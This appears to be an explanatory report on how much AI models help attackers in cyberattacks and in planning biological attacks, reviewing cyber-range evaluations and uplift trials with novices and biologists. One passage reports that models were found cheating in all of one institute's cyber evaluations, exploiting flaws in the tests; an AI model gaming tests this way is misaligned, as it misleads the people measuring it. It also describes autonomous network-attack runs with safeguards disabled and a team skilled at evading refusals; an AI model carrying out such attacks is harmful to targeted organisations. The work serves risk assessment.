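AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

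Long chains of steps are hard for unreliable agents. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability r, and any failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing n steps is rⁿ. For 32 steps, an agent with a 90% success rate per step finishes only 3% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 19%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Real agents can go back and try something else, so the formula underestimates their chances. But it helps explain how a fairly small improvement in a model can turn almost certain failure into frequent success.

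AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, solved all of RAND's challenges but completed an average of only 16 steps of this longer attack, about half.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to establish from this difference that Mythos Preview is the better model. But the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. That range represents an attack on industrial equipment, and the earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary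 office systems.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. AISI's results also show that Mythos was not unique, but this is hardly reassuring, because it means a second company had produced a model within weeks of the first that could complete a 32-step attack.

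An agent's performance also depends on how much its user spends. Users usually pay by the token, a small unit of text that models process. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A patient or well-funded attacker can therefore get further with the same model than a small-budget test would suggest.

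Both ranges lacked active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also tracks progress with shorter tasks that each test one skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. It records or estimates how long each task would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, which AISI sets at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at such tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

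In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. If a horizon starts at T₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

T = T₀ × 2^(t/d)

The estimated doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, while the estimate of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and more than an hour and a half at the faster one.

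Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump. It could no longer tell from its set of tasks, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones (eight hours or more) every time. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, and without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

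The 4.7-month figure is approximate. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. The trend is also based on few models, although leaving out any one of them kept the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two groups used different tasks and found similar rates, so the general pace is better established than either number.

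Harm doesn't necessarily double when the time horizon doubles. Many profitable attacks are short and use well-known flaws, so a model that can work alone for ten hours may add little to them. Other attacks become possible quite suddenly, once a model can complete the whole chain. The doubling times are more useful as a warning about how quickly findings go out of date. RAND published its trial of chatbots in May 2026, four months after the trial ended and about nine months after the newest models in it came out. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the time horizon of the best models would have nearly quadrupled in those nine months.

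### A network with no planted way in

After The Last Ones, AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had much stronger security, including automated protection on its machines, and the designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

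AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the simulation in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one further run cut short by a technical fault. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be chance.

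Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took about five hours, which is the time some headlines gave. A hundred attempts at $168 each would cost about $17,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

Besides applying known techniques, the agents formed hypotheses about how the network worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The best agents therefore no longer fit the common argument that AI adds little to hacking because models only repeat what any attacker could find online. That argument may still apply to a weak chatbot's advice.

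The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. No people were monitoring the network, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. A mistake in the set-up also gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords.

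In July 2026, AISI also reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect skill at exploiting flaws in the test. This is less reassuring in hacking than in most subjects, because much of a hacker's work is looking for unintended ways through a system.

Other features of the test make the result an underestimate. A bigger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person guiding the agent could have improved it. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A novice who got hold of such a model without its safeguards might gain nearly everything the agent can do. An expert would start from a higher level and mainly gain speed and the ability to attack many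 targets at once.

Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. The result also doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy is easier to attack than a large bank because it has no human defenders, but a small company without a security team has none either.

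This evidence doesn't show that every chatbot is a serious hacking tool. AISI found recent open-weight models several months behind on cyber tasks. That contradicts, as a general claim, the Schneier on Security essay's view that smaller open-source models, especially in groups, are just as good as the best commercial ones. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong commercial model, could not solve Zero Energy. Weaker agents may still complete part of an attack. In tests described in Booz Allen's *The offensive frontier AI as the attacker*, only one of 18 models carried out a full attack, but all except one got into the network. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services and has an interest in alarming results, so its figures deserve some caution. They are consistent with Opus 4.6 getting halfway through AISI's 32 steps.

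### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models, and people who play down the danger often argue that this cancels out the help attackers get. The 2024 assessment by Kapoor and colleagues also relied on defenders keeping better tools than attackers.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* explains that defenders can use AI to strengthen their systems and to detect and respond to attacks. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's Paul Chichester says that the British government is finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. These are reasons to expect a large benefit to defenders, but they aren't measurements of it, and an official's impression can't be combined with a success rate from a trial to calculate a net effect.

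The older advantages on each side also don't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many of them. Attackers choose the target and the moment, while defenders have to keep their systems working reliably as they protect them, and face more bureaucracy. But an attacker must get past every layer of defence, attacks take time, and defenders outnumber attackers. Agents work quickly and one person can run many of them, so they especially weaken the protection that time and numbers give defenders.

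Even if AI speeds up the technical work equally for both sides, attackers can come out ahead. Suppose a software company announces a flaw and releases a repair. An attacker needs 10 days to develop a way of exploiting the flaw. A hospital needs 2 days to find out which of its machines have it, then 28 days to test the repair and install it without interrupting patient care. The hospital is exposed for 20 days. Now suppose AI cuts the attacker's work and the hospital's search by nine-tenths, but the testing and installation still take 28 days. The attacker is ready after 1 day and the hospital after just over 28, so the exposure rises to about 27 days. (The numbers are again invented.)

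The outcome is very different if defenders find the flaw first. In *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, New Zealand's NCSC recommends using AI to check code before putting it into service, when a repair is cheap and attackers have had no chance to exploit the flaw. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview partly to give defenders such a head start. Epoch AI puts the cost of the accompanying effort to secure critical software at more than $100 million.

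The claim that defenders gain as much as attackers is therefore most plausible for large software companies, which control their own code and can afford to search it for flaws, and least plausible for organisations that run old systems they cannot easily repair. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* says the advantage may shift to attackers until defensive tools are widely used, and that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up.

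After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, watch continuously for intruders, and take systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them. He acknowledged that the advice was not new. Most of it requires staff and money more than AI, so a small organisation with access to an excellent model could still be unable to follow it.

RAND's studies and AISI's ranges measured only attacks, so they can't show how attackers and defenders compare. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect an intruder and respond, and AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. Such tests will cost more, and their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

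## What chatbots add to biological knowledge and planning

Deliberately starting a disease outbreak requires five broad stages: learning the biology, planning, obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the pathogen. This section covers the first two, which are the easiest to study because volunteers can answer questions and write plans without handling anything dangerous.

Help with biology is harder to measure than help with hacking. A hacker's command usually works or fails within seconds, and researchers can let participants try it on a practice network. Nobody can safely test a plan for a biological attack, so experts have to read it and judge whether it would work.

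### The early dispute

In 2023, students without scientific training spent an hour in an MIT class asking chatbots how someone might obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four, used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard and several other chatbots, then reported what they had learned. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) concluded that language models would make such viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

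The exercise could not support that conclusion, because no group worked with the internet alone. Students could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that this was a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. It showed that chatbots would discuss the subject with novices, but gave weaker evidence that the chatbots made them more capable.

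Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, added the missing comparison. Their study at RAND gave 12 teams of three people seven weeks to plan a biological attack on behalf of a fictional group, such as a doomsday cult. There were four scenarios. In each, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot, using models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two:

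V = √(B × O)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. One team with a chatbot scored 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.4 rather than the 2.9 that an ordinary average would have given.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference far from statistically significant. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory. But only four teams worked without a chatbot, and the 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain. One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to the search engine, so the result partly reflects those refusals.

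A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a chatbot. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans, although both had a chatbot. Another extra team, expert at getting round chatbots' refusals, produced the best plan. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success in biology to diligent reading of scientific papers. However, the graders did not discuss its plan, and discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

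OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Graders did not know who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, accuracy averaged 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledges that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

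The biologists may have gained more because they knew what to ask. But they also had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse questions, and the students didn't, so we can't tell from the trial which explanation is right. Completeness scores also rose, by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students, perhaps only because models write long answers while people don't note down everything they find. Participants who used the model were not measurably faster.

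The biologists' half of this trial is close to a direct test of a weak chatbot that refuses nothing, since GPT-4 is far behind the best models of 2026. GPT-4 improved the experts' answers by less than a point out of ten, and even that gain may have been due to chance. One reason, based on the participants' search records, is that people could find sensitive scientific papers online more easily than OpenAI had expected.

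A fair reading of the evidence in 2024 is that no study had demonstrated an uplift or ruled out a moderate one. The two trials that year reassured many people, but Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither was conclusive. At the end of the year, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with access to the internet. Such small studies could not support so strong a conclusion, especially since the same review criticised their methods as immature.

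### Novices with the models of 2025

Novices have since made large gains on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models.

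People in the model group could choose among several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The others could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. The eight task sets varied widely in length and difficulty.

| Task set | Type of task | Maximum time per task | Score with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in six parts | 13 hours | 53%, against 58% without |
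| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Three programming tasks | 5 hours | 78% on one task, against 17% without; higher on the second; zero for both groups on the third |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with short answers | 6 hours | Higher than without |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology experiments | 1.5 hours | 28%, against 5% without |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical questions about work with pathogens | 1.5 hours | 41%, against 10% without |
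| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Questions on basic laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 25%, higher than without |
| LAB-Bench | Questions on practical biology research | 1.5 hours | 42%, higher than without |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions with short answers | 4 hours | 28%, higher than without |

Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. Novices with models were therefore roughly three and a half times as accurate, though they still got more than four in five answers wrong. The paper's headline claim is that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares how many right answers each group gave for every wrong one. At 5% accuracy, a person gets one answer right for every 19 wrong. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives one right for about every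 4.6 wrong, or 18% accuracy.

Accuracy was low partly because the scoring was strict. On three of the task sets, participants got a question right only if they picked every true statement from a list and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements, and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

These results weaken the argument that a chatbot adds nothing if the same information is already online. Novices in the comparison group could use the whole internet and had up to an hour and a half for each virology question, but answered only 5% correctly. One complained that the available sources were far too complex to understand. Someone who doesn't know the vocabulary may in practice be unable to find a fact that a specialist could find in minutes, and chatbots explain vocabulary well.

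The long virology problem, the only task set where models did not help, may support the same conclusion. The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to search for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this removed much of the models' advantage. But the comparison was small, and the instructions accidentally left out one of the things the graders had meant to score.

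#### Comparisons with experts and with models alone

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts could not use models and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90, so the higher scores on these written tests do not show that the novices had become as capable as the experts.

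More surprisingly, the novices often did worse than a model working alone. The best model scored 49% on the molecular biology questions and 61% on LAB-Bench, compared with the novices' 25% and 42%. Many novices would have done better by copying the model's answer. They beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 28% to 21%, but a few participants had come across its questions posted in full online.

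Novices could therefore gain more from the same models by learning when to trust them. But trusting a model is a good strategy only when it is usually right, and novices cannot easily tell when that is.

The participants were also not typical novices. Six of the eight task sets relied on the same ten people, most of them staff paid by the hour, and some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts. The size of the effect for the general public is therefore less certain. But the gains were large and appeared on most of the task sets, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

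#### What the 89.6% figure means

Zhang and colleagues inferred from a lack of complaints that the models' safeguards had caused participants no trouble. Participants wrote notes after each task, and another language model searched the notes for complaints about refusals. It found none in 89.6% of cases. The paper's summary says that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but the participants did not report this. The instructions for the notes invited people to describe unhelpful or frustrating responses but didn't specifically mention refusals, and someone who met a refusal and moved on might never have mentioned it.

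The percentages in this part of the paper also fit a total of 77 cases, more than the 57 people in the study, so it is unclear what they are percentages of. When the researchers gave the long virology problem directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. The notes are weak evidence that refusals rarely stopped these participants, and they can't show that safeguards hardly matter.

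### Trials with trained biologists

Helping a trained biologist a little could be more dangerous than helping a novice a lot, because the biologist is more likely to complete the later stages. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. If models mainly helped those people, a trial that tested only novices would miss most of the danger.

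Anthropic reports trials with biologists in its system cards, the documents it publishes about testing new models. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training wrote protocols (detailed laboratory instructions) for a virology task. Those with the model reportedly averaged 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet. That gap equals 2.7 points on a ten-point scale, about three times what OpenAI found among experts in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different tasks and grading, but it is consistent with models having become considerably more useful to specialists.

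The biologists' protocols still contained serious mistakes. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an independent online summary of the system card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants using the model and 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 2*, the summary's chapter on safety tests, adds that nobody produced a complete protocol. It also gives an average of 5.6 failures for Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6 and should have done worse. Opus 4.6 may have been less useful than Opus 4.5 for this task, but it is more likely that the averages vary a good deal by chance.

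Anthropic ran a second trial, in which participants planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Experts who probed the model separately rated its helpfulness at a median of 2 out of 4, and none gave it the highest rating. According to the summary, the model saved experts time with specific, usable information, but it made plans too complicated and was poor at judging what was feasible.

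Working alone, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the score of the novices who had help in the 2026 study and more than twice that of the experts. But answering hard questions about experiments is only part of writing complete instructions, in which every step has to be right.

Anthropic was less reassuring about its next models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, it says that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources. The company still placed the model below its capability threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic has commercial reasons to place its own models below a threshold that would require more safeguards, so its admission of doubt is more informative than the placement itself.

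### Better plans that would still fail

The graders in the trials counted improvements, but a plan is dangerous only if no fatal error remains. A plan with four fatal errors is better than one with seven, though neither would work. The results could therefore mean that models have added nothing to the danger so far, or that people are getting steadily closer to a plan that would work.

A simple model shows why the count can mislead. Suppose that critical errors occur independently of one another, that a plan contains λ of them on average, and that a single one is enough to ruin it. The chance that a plan contains none is then approximately

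P = e^(−λ)

| Average number of critical errors | Chance of a plan with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.14% |
| 4.3 | 1.4% |
| 2.0 | 14% |
| 1.0 | 37% |

The first two averages are for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Under these assumptions, a flawless plan is ten times as likely with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, but still very unlikely. A further improvement of the same size, from 4.3 errors to 2.0, would raise the chance to 14%. A steady fall in errors could therefore look harmless for several generations of models and then quickly become dangerous.

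The percentages only illustrate the arithmetic, since real errors are not independent. If a model always makes the same mistake at one difficult step, the average number of errors could fall from 6.6 to 1 and every plan would still fail. Anyone judging the danger would need to know which errors remained and whether the same ones appeared in every plan.

How much a mistake in a plan matters also depends on who uses it. A specialist might correct the mistake before starting, or work out from a failed experiment what went wrong, while a novice might follow the same instructions and never understand why they failed. An error that graders call critical is therefore less of an obstacle to specialists, who most need watching. But graders can find only the mistakes that are visible on paper, and a plan that satisfies them might still fail in practice.

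An average score of 0.64 is ambiguous for similar reasons. Participants could have earned the extra points on routine steps that any competent biologist would eventually have got right, or on the one step where people usually fail. Help with that step is far more serious, but the average doesn't show which kind of help participants received. It also doesn't mean that the protocols had a 64% chance of working.

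### Whether knowledge was ever the main obstacle

The argument over these trials rests on an older disagreement about why biological attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues note that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database over 50 years involved a biological weapon, and that their median death toll was zero. Sceptics of the AI risk see such a record as a sign that these attacks are very hard to carry out, but it could also mean that hardly anyone has tried.

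Peppin and colleagues are sceptical, arguing that getting information is an early stage that causes no harm until somebody has produced a dangerous organism and released it. They say this takes equipment, materials and specialist training, which a chatbot cannot supply. They also cite a US commission on biotechnology, which said in January 2024 that language models provided no information that wasn't already on the internet.

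*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot get from written instructions. RAND published the paper less than two years after its own red-team study had found no significant gain. Brent and McKelvey cite the counterexample of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They use this case, and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses, to list what a person needs to succeed at a technical project, and claim that a language model can put all of it into words.

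Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024 (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B). They report that the models gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task that also applies to dangerous viruses, and conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. If they are right, even a two-year-old chatbot could be seriously dangerous if misused.

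Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. Nobody in the conversations went on to do the laboratory work, and there was no comparison with what a person could have learned without a model. The people asking the questions could also tell whether the answers were accurate, which a novice often can't. In the Norwegian case, one determined person succeeded at chemistry, but the case doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Growing living organisms may also demand different skills.

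Sceptics argue that chatbots only repeat what anyone could find online, and that a person who has the right information may still be unable to use it. Newer evidence from Zhang and colleagues makes the first claim hard to defend for novices, who could not find or understand the answers with the internet alone. History offers some support for their finding, since Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of a biological attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to its poor understanding of the bacterium involved. Written tests and planning exercises cannot refute the second claim, because participants never have to make anything work in a laboratory.

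## What chatbots add to laboratory work

Work in a wet lab, where people handle living cells, chemicals and equipment, is a harder test than written questions. A careless mistake can kill the cells, and a beginner may not notice for days. Few researchers have run such tests, because they take months to prepare and must be safe even when a beginner makes errors.

### Eight weeks with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest test so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

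All participants first had four hours of training in using chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out.

The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three formed the core sequence, which modeled how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that can't multiply by itself. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. Participants got the goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant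 ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Task | Success with models | Success with internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 4 (−9 to 17) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 14 (−2 to 28) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6 (−5 to 18) |
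| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 4 (−6 to 13) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 (−10 to 7) |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completing all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with models completed all three, compared with five without. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant.

Refusals probably had little effect on this result, because the tasks were harmless and the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The trial is therefore close to a direct test of a permissive chatbot. Its models dated from mid-2025 and were well behind the best by the end of 2026, so the trial is also the best available evidence on how much a weak chatbot that answers almost anything helps novices with laboratory work.

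Cheating in the control group doesn't explain the result either. The researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and only four people in the group admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

### What the trial rules out

On the main outcome, people with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

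The trial is more informative about absolute gains than relative ones. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that success would rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, or by about 22 percentage points. The upper end of the interval is about 7 points, so the data rule out a gain close to 22. But a model could still double the success rate, which is only slightly less than the relative increase they assumed. Hardly anyone succeeded without a model, so doubling the rate would have added fewer than 7 points.

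Because so few participants succeeded, the trial could also easily have missed an effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models doubled the odds of success, from about one success for every 14 failures to one for every 7, and a 73% chance if they tripled the odds.

The main result depends on the nine people who finished, and if two more of those with models had finished, their group would have come out ahead. The nine also seem to have been unusually capable, since only about four people in the whole trial would be expected to finish if success at cloning were unrelated to success at producing the virus. Novices who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly double the odds of success at cell culture, a difference about as large as that between having the models and not having them. The average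 over all the novices is therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot would help the few who could complete the work.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that uses each task's result to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that people with AI models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5%. This estimate is more precise than the main result, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded, and the method assumes that the tasks are similar enough to combine.

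Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 beside the success rates of 5% and 7%. That range comes from the combined model and is much narrower than the interval for the main result alone, so putting it beside those rates makes the trial look more conclusive than it was.

If the combined estimate is about right, the chatbots of mid-2025 gave novices modest help with laboratory work and probably did not triple their chances of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst case. Their participants may have used the models poorly, and people have since built tools that connect models to specialised biological software.

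### Signs of partial help

The best evidence that the models helped comes from cell culture. A gap at least that large had a 5.9% probability of arising by chance, just above the usual 5% cut-off, but that figure comes from a one-sided test, which only looks for a benefit. The more usual two-sided test would put the probability at roughly 10%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant on the one-sided test, with 80% of those with models succeeding against 63% of those without. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

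The group with models also tended to get further in the other tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step in 21 of the 22 cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead at every step. Hong and colleagues estimated the probability of a real benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

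What partial progress means depends on why people stopped. Someone who ran out of time after eight weeks might have finished in twelve, in which case the trial underestimates how much the models help. More time would have helped little if the person was stuck on a step for which the models had no good answer. In the cloning task, the group with models led at every step except the last.

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is even less conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and laboratory tests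 confirmed that three people with the model and two without it had made the protein.

The final difference between the groups is one person, and the confidence interval runs from about 30 percentage points worse to 60 points better. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and narrowed any gap between them.

In early sessions, the Los Alamos researchers watched people use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button that did not exist on the equipment. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its answers were so long that users lost time reading them.

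### Why the models' advice did not help more

In the larger trial, people with models sent them an average of 23 messages a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or careful handling look like. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a photograph. People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at cell culture.

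Over the eight weeks, people who had the models became less confident that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that they would have. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models often quickly produced plausible but wrong answers.

This did a lot of damage in molecular cloning. Before handling anything, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a method that could join them. They could make both choices on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to find where they had gone wrong. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security.

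In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials for the task had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 succeeded, so most seemed to have failed in the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also asked for the wrong pieces of DNA and then used those. They counted again, using what each person did in their last attempt.

| Stage | People with models, out of 77 |
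|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 48 never tried a workable plan, and the other 17 had one but failed to carry it out. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that both bad advice and a lack of practical skill held people back.

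The evidence for this is good. However, the 41% success rate may be too high for the group as a whole, because people who recognised the right answer among several wrong ones may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If everyone who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the people who had only the internet.

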